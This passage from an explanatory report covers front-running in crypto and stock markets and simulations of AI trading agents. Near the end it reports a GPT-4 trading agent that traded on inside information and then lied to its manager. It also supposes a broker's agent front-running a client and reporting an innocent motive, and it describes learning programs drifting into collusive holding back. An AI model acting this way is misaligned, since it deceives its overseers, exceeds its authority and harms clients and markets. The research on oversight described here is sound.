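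Traders can still sandwich orders on a blockchain without a public mempool. Solana forwards transactions only to the computers that are about to assemble blocks, but Heimbach and colleagues found 28 million sandwiches there, which earned $383 million before fees.

### How the law has treated it

The loose sense of "front-running" fits a sandwich better than it fits most of what HFTs do, because the sandwiching program trades ahead of a specific order that it can read in full. The legal sense fits poorly, because a searcher reading the mempool has no client and uses public information. Daian and colleagues noted that nobody in these markets acts as a broker, but some people gain similar advantages from their position in the network. A service that received private orders and traded ahead of them would be much closer to a dishonest broker.

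In the best-known US case, prosecutors accused the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of stealing $25 million from front-runners in about 12 seconds in 2023. Prosecutors said the brothers baited sandwich programs with orders, used false data to obtain a block's contents from a relay early, and rearranged the transactions so that the programs were left with nearly worthless tokens.

In November 2026 a federal judge acquitted the brothers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. Basis Desk's *Judge Acquits MIT Brothers in $25M MEV Wire Fraud Case* (2026) says the judge, Jessica Clarke, found that prosecutors hadn't proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) says the false data didn't affect how the relay behaved.

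The ruling doesn't settle whether sandwiching an investor is legal, because the alleged victims were the sandwich programs. These programs are still tempting targets because they react automatically to orders that anyone can place. In June 2026, somebody used a trap to take about $7.5 million from Jaredfromsubway, a notorious sandwich program, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M*.

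### What carries over to stock exchanges

A sandwich on Ethereum depends on conditions that stock exchanges don't offer. On a stock exchange, an HFT usually learns of a large order only when the first child order trades, and has to guess how much remains. It can't buy a guaranteed place on both sides of the next child order. If it buys ahead and the investor stops buying, it is left holding the shares.

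Market makers on a stock exchange can withdraw their offers when a huge order arrives, while a pool keeps trading at whatever price its formula produces. The result resembles the one-cent share trades of May 2010. US price bands would now block such share trades during the day, but the AAVE pool had no equivalent.

Price impact works similarly on Ethereum and on stock exchanges, so splitting an order and setting a sensible price limit help in both markets. In both, fast programs also compete for position, which transfers part of their profits to whoever controls access. Stock exchanges collect this money by selling the fast data and server space that firms need to get into the queue first, rather than by auctioning places in it.

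The twelve seconds between Ethereum blocks give a person more time to act than a race between stock exchanges does. The sender can replace a waiting transaction by offering a higher fee, but programs may have already read the original and can bid too. The sender's most important decision is therefore whether to sign the transaction in the first place.

The public ledger makes it far easier to reconstruct what happened after a trade. Bankless' *Aave Swapper Loses $50M to Slippage* reported an analyst's estimate of the builder's reward on the day of the March swap, while investigators of the 2010 crash needed months to work out what had happened. But exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the 2010 crash, and no official had the power to cancel the Ethereum trader's swap.

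## Hyperliquid, 2026: large orders that everyone can see coming

On Ethereum, programs trade ahead of orders they can read in advance. Traders on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange whose records are also public, can choose to announce a large order, and those who do seem to suffer very little front-running.

Hyperliquid is an exchange for perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Its volume averaged $6.6 billion a day in July 2026, according to *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026). It uses an order book, as stock exchanges do, instead of automated pools like those on Ethereum. Its network processes messages in blocks, typically about 68 milliseconds apart, and an ordinary order becomes public only when its block is final. Every order, cancellation and trade carries the sender's wallet address, a permanent code that doesn't reveal the owner's name.

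### Two opposite predictions

A trader who wants to buy or sell a large amount can use a time-weighted average price (TWAP) order. The trader chooses the total size and a running time between five minutes and 24 hours, and the exchange sends a piece of the order to the market every 30 seconds. Everyone can see the order's direction, total size and running time one to two seconds before the first piece trades.

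Suppose somebody announces that they will buy $1.2 million of ether futures over an hour, in about 120 purchases of $10,000. A front-runner has time to buy $200,000 of the same futures before the first purchase. If the announced purchases then push the price up by 0.2%, the front-runner can sell for a profit of $400 before fees. The theory of predatory trading predicts this behaviour.

Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, reached the opposite conclusion. Sellers normally charge a large buyer more in case the buyer is better informed. But a buyer with secret information would be unlikely to publish an order and then wait an hour for it to fill, because the information might come out first. So sellers can treat the announced order as harmless and charge less. The announcement also tells potential sellers when to turn up and how much the buyer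 wants.

In this theory, traders who announce their orders usually lower their own costs, but they may raise or lower everyone else's. If harmless traders announce their orders, the remaining orders look more suspicious, and the traders who placed them may pay more.

### What other traders did

*Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) tested these predictions on 465,000 announced orders in 199 Hyperliquid markets between July 2025 and March 2026. It compared these orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones, reconstructed by joining trades that the same wallet made in the same direction with pauses of less than 30 minutes. Most orders in both groups were small, with a median of about $9,100 for announced orders and $8,500 for unannounced ones.

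To study how other traders reacted, the researchers took about 184,000 announced orders that were for at least $10,000 and lasted at least five minutes. For each order, they picked ten random times in the same market on the same day and checked whether the market changed more after the announcement than after those times.

| | Prediction if front-runners dominate | Prediction of sunshine trading | Result |
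|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | Fewer offers for the announced buyer | More offers | Slight tilt towards the announced order |
| Other traders' market orders | More in the same direction | Fewer in the same direction | Share in the same direction fell by 1.4 percentage points, from 50.9% |
| Price just before the first piece | Moves against the order | Hardly moves | Moved by about 0.06 basis points |
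| Price movement over the whole order | Larger than for unannounced orders | Smaller | About 10 basis points smaller |

The tilt in the order book was real but small. If $1 million of bids and offers near the current price were split evenly, a tilt of the measured size would shift the split to about $508,500 on the side the announced order would trade against and $491,500 on the other. This doesn't prove that the announcement attracted sellers, because other buyers were taking fewer of the existing offers, which would tilt the book even if no new seller arrived. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also widened slightly.

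A price rise of 0.06 basis points would add about $7 to the cost of a $1.2 million purchase. Barone and Lillo found no sign that other traders were getting ahead of the later pieces of an order, and concluded that there was "little to no evidence" of front-running.

Occasional front-running could still be missed in an average. If front-runners moved the price by five basis points before one order in a hundred, the average would rise by only 0.05 basis points. But widespread front-running is unlikely, because front-runners have the most to gain from large orders, and around these the order book tilted further and other traders' share of trading in the same direction fell more.

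### How much cheaper is an announced order?

The saving of 10 basis points comes from comparing orders of similar size, duration and share of trading. It is a difference in how far the price moved between the start and end of an order, which isn't the same as a difference in the average price the trader paid. A buyer whose purchases push the price up steadily pays only about half of the final increase on average.

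The saving also seems to disappear for the orders that most resemble a pension fund's. These are the average price movements against the trader by the end of the order, before any adjustment for other differences:

| Length of order | Order's share of trading while it ran | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 to 23 minutes | 0.8% to 12% | 16.3 basis points | 9.4 basis points |
| 3.7 to 23 minutes | Over 12% | 19.1 | 12.9 |
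| Over 23 minutes | 0.8% to 12% | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Over 23 minutes | Over 12% | 19.8 | 20.7 |

A few hundred very active wallets also strongly influence the result. When Barone and Lillo gave every wallet equal weight, the saving was 7 basis points. When they left out the busiest 1% of wallets and counted every remaining order equally, it was 2.2. Allowing for the similarity between orders from the same wallet, the main estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 basis points.

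Part of the difference may come from the timing of the trades. TWAP orders trade at an even pace, while unannounced orders do about 18% of their trading in the last twentieth of their duration, so the price when they end includes the effect of that final burst. But some of the saving lasts, since announced orders had still moved the price by about 5 basis points less well after the orders had finished.

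Barone and Lillo found no clear sign that traders who didn't announce their orders paid more because others did. Announced orders made up only 3.8% of the volume traded with market orders, so any such effect would probably be too small to detect.

### Those with least to hide

Traders choose whether to announce their orders, and those who do may be the ones with no secret information. Their orders would then move the price less even if nobody read the announcements. About 93% of unannounced orders came from traders who never announced anything.

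Among the 7,174 traders who used both methods, announced orders left about 7 basis points less lasting price movement than unannounced ones. Differences between traders therefore can't fully explain the result. But the same trader could announce routine orders and hide those based on research. These traders were also less likely to announce larger orders, with the chance of an announcement falling by about six percentage points when the order size doubled.

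Other traders may be able to recognise harmless orders without an announcement. Zhai ranked wallets by how far the price moved in their favour in the ten seconds after they traded, and the ranking stayed fairly stable from one ten-day period to the next. After trades by the top tenth of wallets, the price kept moving in their favour, by about 2 basis points within ten seconds. TWAP pieces had a much smaller effect that soon faded, which suggests they carried little information. However, unannounced trades by the bottom 80% of wallets had much the same effect. Some of the saving may therefore come from a wallet's record of harmless trades rather than the announcement.

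Barone and Lillo state that they compared orders as traders chose to send them, not the same order with and without an announcement. Their results are encouraging for a trader who has no private information and is considering announcing an order. The results don't show what would happen if an exchange made everyone announce, because the announced orders would then include informed ones.

Traders also don't have to complete the orders they announce. Of the TWAP orders that began to trade, 34% ended because the trader cancelled them and another 15% because the exchange stopped them, usually for lack of collateral. A trader could in principle announce a fake purchase to push the price up, a version of the spoofing that Navinder Sarao admitted to. The reward would probably be small, because the price typically fell back by only 0.45 basis points in the minute after a cancellation, or 1.6 if the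 cancelled part was large.

### An oil fund that announced its trades

Older evidence comes from the United States Oil Fund (USO), which holds oil futures instead of oil. Futures expire, so every month the fund had to sell its contracts and buy ones that expired later, which traders call rolling. USO published the dates on its website, and anyone could estimate the amounts from the fund's size. In February 2009 it sold about 85,000 contracts in one day, 16% of that day's trading in the expiring contract. A trader told *The Wall Street Journal* that it was very easy to profit from the fund.

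Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues studied 12 of these rolls in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (2015), using the US futures regulator's records of individual accounts. Trading conditions were slightly better on roll days than on days shortly before. In the expiring contract, the gap between the best bid and offer narrowed from 1.17 to 1.13 basis points, and buyers' bids near the best price rose from 48 to 53 contracts. The number of accounts supplying bids and offers in the next contract rose from 860 to 1,416.

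Some traders did get ahead of the fund by selling the expiring contract in the days before the roll, then buying it from the fund on the day. This is front-running in the loose sense, but it can help the fund by spreading the pressure on the price over several days. Whether it helps depends largely on how quickly the early sales' effect on the price wears off. If 2% of the remaining effect disappears every second, 30% is left after a minute and hardly any after an hour. At that rate, selling a few seconds before the fund would do far more harm than selling the day before.

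It was hard to predict to the second when trades for USO would happen, because USO agreed to trade at the day's official closing price and its trading partners decided when to make their own offsetting trades. On Hyperliquid, everyone knows to the second when the next piece of a TWAP order is due. The lack of front-running there is therefore more surprising than it was for USO, and it suggests that traders compete strongly to take the other side of these orders.

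The rolls still cost USO about 25 basis points each, or 3% a year. Bessembinder and colleagues consider this moderate for such large trades. Nobody knows what USO would have paid if it had kept its plans secret. Hyperliquid's records make it easier to compare the costs of trading with and without such secrecy.

### 10 October 2025: sellers who couldn't wait

Unlike a trader who announces an order, a trader who has borrowed too much may not be able to choose a calm moment or cancel if the price gets worse. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 of collateral for a $10,000 position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange might sell the position after a 9% fall. Traders call this forced sale a liquidation. As with stop orders, one liquidation can trigger another.

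On 10 October 2025, sudden news about tariffs set off the largest wave of liquidations that crypto futures had seen. On Hyperliquid, 88% of the forced selling after the crash began took place within 30 minutes, according to *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026). In the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions. Only $64 million of this went through the order book, and a backstop fund took over most of the rest.

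When this wasn't enough, the exchange used auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side to cover the losers' debts. It closed about $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, by Chitra's count.

Like the sales of traders who announce their orders, the forced sales revealed no secret information about what a currency was worth, because the sellers had simply run out of collateral. Open positions on Hyperliquid are also public, so other traders could estimate where the next liquidations would start. Yet the price impact that traders faced in six major contracts averaged three to nine times its normal level, which suggests that knowing a seller is uninformed is not enough to make buyers come forward.

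The likely reason is that buyers had other things to fear. Even when a seller knows nothing that buyers don't, the news may still be bad and thousands of other positions may be close to liquidation. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) simulated trading strategies on data from Binance, a larger crypto exchange. In a major flash crash, strategies that posted bids and offers had very different results from strategies that traded against those orders. The paper attributes this to adverse selection, the risk that whoever accepts an offer knows better where the price is going.

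The forced sales don't seem to have set off a runaway chain reaction within Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma estimates that every $100 of them triggered another $10 to $20. At $20, the initial $100 would lead to $125 of forced sales in total. But the backstop kept most of the sales out of the order book, and the estimate leaves out any feedback through other exchanges, where most crypto futures trade.

None of these studies looked for traders who deliberately sold ahead of the liquidations, so they can't show whether predatory trading hurt the victims. In theory the conditions were ideal for it, because the sellers had no choice and prices were slow to recover. Barone and Lillo's results offer little reassurance to a distressed seller, because they are averages over eight months, and the one evening of 10 October has little influence on them.

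Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the danger. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) attributes it to thin order books that were, in principle, visible beforehand. Garcia Seuma tested this idea on seven crypto crashes and found that neither the amount of borrowing nor how thin the order book was predicted how severe a crash would be. A detailed map of the prices at which positions would be liquidated might predict severity better, but Garcia Seuma hasn't tested one.

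### What traders and the exchange could control

Traders who announce a TWAP order have 30 seconds between pieces to reconsider, and many do. Cancelled orders typically stopped after about a fifth of the planned amount had traded. The exchange also required each piece to trade within 3% of the current price. It added an optional price limit for TWAP orders only in August 2026. Before then, users traded without that safeguard, as Waddell & Reed had in 2010.

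A trader with borrowed money can borrow less or add collateral only until the price reaches the liquidation level, when the exchange's software takes over. The exchange decides in advance whose profitable positions to close if the losers can't pay. Hyperliquid starts with the traders who have the highest combination of profit and borrowing. Chitra used Hyperliquid's public records to check how this rule worked on 10 October, and estimated that it took $45 million to $52 million more from profitable traders than the exchange needed to cover the losses.

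## Simulated markets: what may change when the traders are learning systems

Waddell & Reed's selling algorithm, the sandwich programs on Ethereum and Hyperliquid's liquidation software all followed rules that people had written. Firms can now also use programs that learn their own trading rules, or that read the news and reason in words before they trade. Little is publicly known about how these programs behave in real markets, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

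### Fixed rules, learned rules and language models

A fixed-rule program does the same thing whenever the same conditions arise, and the fastest ones respond in under a microsecond.

A reinforcement-learning program starts without a strategy. It tries different actions, receives a score for each one (such as the profit it made), and gradually favours those that scored well. Learning takes many rounds, usually in a simulation, but the result can be as simple as a table of the best action in each situation. A computer can look up an entry in far less than a millisecond, so learned strategies can in principle trade at high-frequency speeds.

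A trading agent built on a language model reads prices, news and its own notes, writes out its reasoning and then chooses an order. This often takes seconds. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists the delay among the main obstacles to using such agents. The agents are far too slow for the races in London, but fast enough to react to a parent order that runs for an hour. They can also affect fast trading indirectly, by writing code or choosing settings for a quicker program.

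In June 2026, trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly, according to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Some language models have already traded real money in public trials. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded crypto perpetual futures and most lost money over a short season.

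### A crash in a simulated order book

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could choose the better of two ways to limit a crash. The model didn't trade. The simulated traders followed programmed formulas, although one could gradually shift towards whichever of two strategies had been more profitable.

Each simulation lasts 96 steps. At step 8, an account suddenly sells 160 to 240 units, although their underlying value has not changed. Suppose it sells 200 units in a market where the price is 10,000 and the market maker normally bids for 40 units at each price level. Three mechanisms can then deepen the fall in price.

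First, the market maker divides the number of units sold by the number in its ten best bids, then lowers its prices by 40 ticks times the result. Here that is 40 × 200/400, or 20 ticks.

The market maker may also withdraw some of its orders. The number of units it offers to trade at each price becomes

Q = Q₀ × max(0.25, 1 − βσ/κ)

where Q₀ is the normal number. The stress σ is the fall since before the sale plus the size of the latest price change, both in half-ticks. The constants β and κ set how strongly the market maker reacts. If the price has settled 20 ticks lower, σ is 40. With β at 0.5 and κ at 40, the market maker then bids for only 20 units at each price.

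The third mechanism is forced selling by a trader that has bought with borrowed money. Suppose this trader holds 200 units, has 102,000 of its own money in the position and must keep that money at or above 5% of the position's value. If the price falls 20 ticks, it has 98,000 left but needs 99,800, so it has to sell. If it must sell a quarter of its position, another 50 units reach a market with half its usual bids. In the 2010 crash, by contrast, the feedback worked through trading volume.

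The model had to choose an intervention that would take effect four steps before the shock. It could either halve the borrower's position or place a bid for 40 units at the best price in every step. In some runs it had only a description of the market, while in others it could first try the interventions in a copy of the market with different random trades. The simulator then carried out both interventions in the test market, so Lu and colleagues could calculate exactly how much worse a wrong choice was.

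The only complete results in the main test are for Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

| What Luna had to go on | Best choice, out of 48 | Average loss from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| A description only | 30 | 8.9 |
| Fake experiments, with results from another market | 33 | 6.5 |
| Experiments in a copy of the market | 37 | 3.8 |
| Experiments in a simpler copy, where no trader changed strategy | 44 | 2.7 |

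Access to the full copy reduced the average loss by 57%. The losses are in the simulator's own units, which Lu and colleagues didn't convert into money. The difference between real and fake experiments could be due to chance, so part of the benefit may come from seeing crash statistics of any kind. Two other versions of the model returned too few answers for a comparison.

This modestly supports simulating a crash before choosing how to respond. It doesn't show that a language model could manage a crash in progress, and a real regulator wouldn't know that a shock was four steps away.

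### How much depends on the designer

Some of the fragility in CrashGym comes from its design. In every simulation, the market maker cuts its orders from 400 units per price to between 24 and 56 at the moment of the shock, whatever the price does. The borrower's own money can also cover only 5% of its position at the start, while the required minimum can be as high as 7%. In that case, forced selling would begin after the shock even if the price hadn't moved.

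CrashGym also has only one market maker and one exchange. In a real market, a rival might step in when a market maker withdraws, or an arbitrageur might bring buyers from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested their results only in this one kind of artificial crash and make no claim about historical markets.

A simulation's design can affect what appears to cause a crisis. Novotny simulated two linked markets in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) and found that market makers' withdrawal thinned the order book but didn't by itself cause a lasting shortage of bids or offers. The other traders who supplied orders placed them around an estimate of the asset's true value. If a share worth $50 fell to $48, they kept bidding close to $50, which pulled the price back up. When Novotny made them place orders around the latest price instead, nothing pulled the price back, and forced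 sales could keep the market under stress.

If this holds in real markets, it matters a lot whether AI traders form their own view of an asset's value or rely on its price. But Novotny measured how often one side of the order book was empty, not how far the price fell.

Starting from real data helps only partly. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, began with 66 sharp falls in Bitcoin futures. They asked a language model how cautious or aggressive four types of trader would be, fixed those settings and ran 500 simulations. The price crashed in 17.6% of them, compared with 15.2% using settings from earlier research and 0.8% using broad random settings. The language model's settings were therefore much better than random ones, but not clearly better than the older, hand-picked ones.

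Extreme price movements were also far too rare in the simulation. A standard measure of how common they are was about 295 times lower than in the real data. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the real data came only from periods around crashes, but Pham and colleagues attribute part of the gap to simulated traders who act independently and never copy one another.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

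Traders are herding when they disregard their own information and copy others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment on financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.

In the simpler version of the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The best strategy is to follow the signal every time, because the price already reflects the earlier trades. The models followed their signals in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

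In the second version, there is usually no news and the asset is worth 50. Traders with a signal know there is news, but the market maker who sets the price doesn't, so the price adjusts too slowly and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

| Second version | Professionals | Language models | Language models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
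| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one round, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. It ignored the information in the earlier purchases. The right decision was to buy, because with that information the asset was worth about 83 even after a bad signal.

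When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable decisions, their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 and they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions. A trading firm would want the more profitable behaviour, so the guided models probably better indicate how firms' agents would trade. All four models are now old, and trivial details could change their decisions. When the researchers labelled good news red and bad news green, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5% to 50.8%.

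Traders can also act alike without copying one another. The experiment gave the models separate private signals, whereas real trading agents may all read the same headline. Suppose 100 funds use AI agents, each with a 5% chance of misreading a day's news and selling by mistake. If their errors are independent, about five funds sell by mistake on a typical day. If they all use the same model and make the same errors, all 100 sell by mistake on about one day in 20, and none do on the other days. The average number of mistaken sales is the same, but a crash is much more likely when the funds make the same errors.

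*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raises the same concern, that a market able to cope with random errors may not cope with shared ones. Some evidence supports this. Ren and colleagues cite simulations in which similar prompts led agents to trade alike, and a study in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) identifies the biggest gap in this research, which is that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress. Even slow agents could cause trouble in a stressed market. If many of them decided to sell the same share on the same morning, their parent orders would compete for buyers, and much faster programs would react to every child order.

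### Avoiding competition without an agreement

Learning systems could also make large orders more expensive on ordinary days. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that have some information about an asset's value and use reinforcement learning to decide how much to trade. The speculators could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively on their information than they would have under competition, which kept their profits above the competitive level.

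An invented example shows why holding back is profitable. A fund with no special information buys 10,000 shares worth $50 each. Each 1,000 shares of net buying raises the price by 5 cents, so the fund alone would push the price to $50.50. Two firms that know the shares are worth $50 sell to the fund, with all three trading at the same price, and later buy the shares back at $50.

| Shares sold by A and B | Price | Fund's extra cost | A's profit | B's profit |
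|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,333 each (competing) | $50.17 | $1,667 | $556 | $556 |
| 2,500 each (holding back) | $50.25 | $2,500 | $625 | $625 |
| 3,750 by A and 2,500 by B | $50.19 | $1,875 | $703 | $469 |

When both firms hold back, each earns more and the fund's extra cost rises by half. But each firm could earn still more by selling more while the other holds back, as A does in the last row. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which learning programs come to hold back despite this incentive.

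One mechanism is a threat that the programs discover by trial and error. If the price shows that somebody has traded too much, both programs compete hard for a while. Program A gains $78 by selling more once but loses about $69 on each later order while the two compete, so after two such orders it is worse off. This works only when there is little random trading, because otherwise the programs can't distinguish a rival's large order from noise.

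The other is a flaw in how they learn. A program may lose money on a large order because of random trades by others. It then gives large orders a low score and stops trying them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. If every program learns this way, they all end up trading timidly, even in markets where the threat wouldn't work.

The researchers concluded that this can reduce market liquidity, which would generally make large orders more expensive to fill. But they didn't simulate a pension fund's parent order, and the effect on its cost depends on which side the programs take. If the programs were buying alongside an informed fund, as the back-runners in Sweden did, more timid buying would make the fund's order cheaper.

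The investors' own programs may also learn not to compete. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) study this possibility among programs that learn to execute large orders. Two funds selling the same share would both save money if their programs learned not to try to sell before each other.

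Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling such behaviour collusion, which he takes to mean a secret agreement, usually for a dishonest purpose. He has a point, because calling it collusion, like calling it "front-running", stretches a term for deliberate wrongdoing to cover programs that merely respond to prices. But the fund in the example still pays $833 more, and a law against secret agreements may not help if there was no agreement.

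### What central banks and regulators have said

Officials worry mainly that AI traders will act alike. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported. Ren and colleagues summarise several later positions:

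| Authority | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators | March 2025 | Risks include many firms' dependence on a few AI and cloud providers |
| Bank of England | April 2025 | AI traders with similar positions could amplify shocks |
| FINRA | December 2025 | Firms should test and monitor AI agents and keep people involved in overseeing them |
| ESMA, the EU's securities regulator | February 2026 | A firm is fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, and must be able to explain its AI |
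| US banking regulators | April 2026 | New guidance on the risks of banks' models doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents |

The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that financial firms weren't yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. Its letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), also rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to study herding in a simulated market where language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed the work as ongoing in June. The project's aims include comparing the models with rule-based traders and testing whether they amplify price movements under stress, an experiment that has been missing from the research.

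In her June speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic. She asked whether markets need new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash.

### Explaining a trade afterwards

If people can't supervise every trade, good records and explanations help, but they don't replace live supervision. A person can spend days examining a decision that an agent made in seconds, and a firm that can't find out why its agent sold won't know how to stop it from happening again. But even a perfect record wouldn't have stopped Citigroup's mistaken order. Ren and colleagues don't rank records above live controls, because they think firms need controls to decide whether to block an action and records to explain it.

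In a fictional example, an agent reads a false headline about the chipmaker Nvidia and, on day 1, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss prompts a review on day 9. The order records show both purchases, but to find the cause, the reviewer also needs to know when the agent stored the belief, where it came from and which orders relied on it.

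Ren and colleagues looked for five things in studies of trading agents: the information the agent used and when it arrived, its stated reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the version of the model, and any human approval. No study recorded more than three. The agent's reasoning was among the easiest to find, but it is the least reliable. In *Strategic Deception*, an experiment they describe, researchers pressured a GPT-4 trading agent and gave it inside information. The agent usually traded on the information, then gave its manager a false reason. A broker's agent that knew about a client's order could likewise trade ahead of it, which is front-running in the legal sense, and report an innocent motive.

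Repeating the decision isn't a reliable check either. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, another study in the survey, leading models gave the same answer to identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models were almost perfectly consistent, but only 20% to 42% accurate. The supplier may also have updated the model since the trade.

Automatic live controls did better in a small test. In *Authority-Inference Separation*, an agent could only propose trades, and ordinary software checked whether each trade was allowed. The software blocked all 36 unauthorised trades and let through all eight legitimate ones. An agent with the rules written into its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. The software check resembles the hard blocks at Citigroup. Such checks can't stop a bad trade that is authorised.

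To investigate a crash caused by many similar agents, investigators would need to combine records from different firms, even if each firm's own records were complete. The US audit trail could show that 100 accounts had sold at the same moment, but not that all of them had taken advice from the same model. Ren and colleagues found no study that had recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market.
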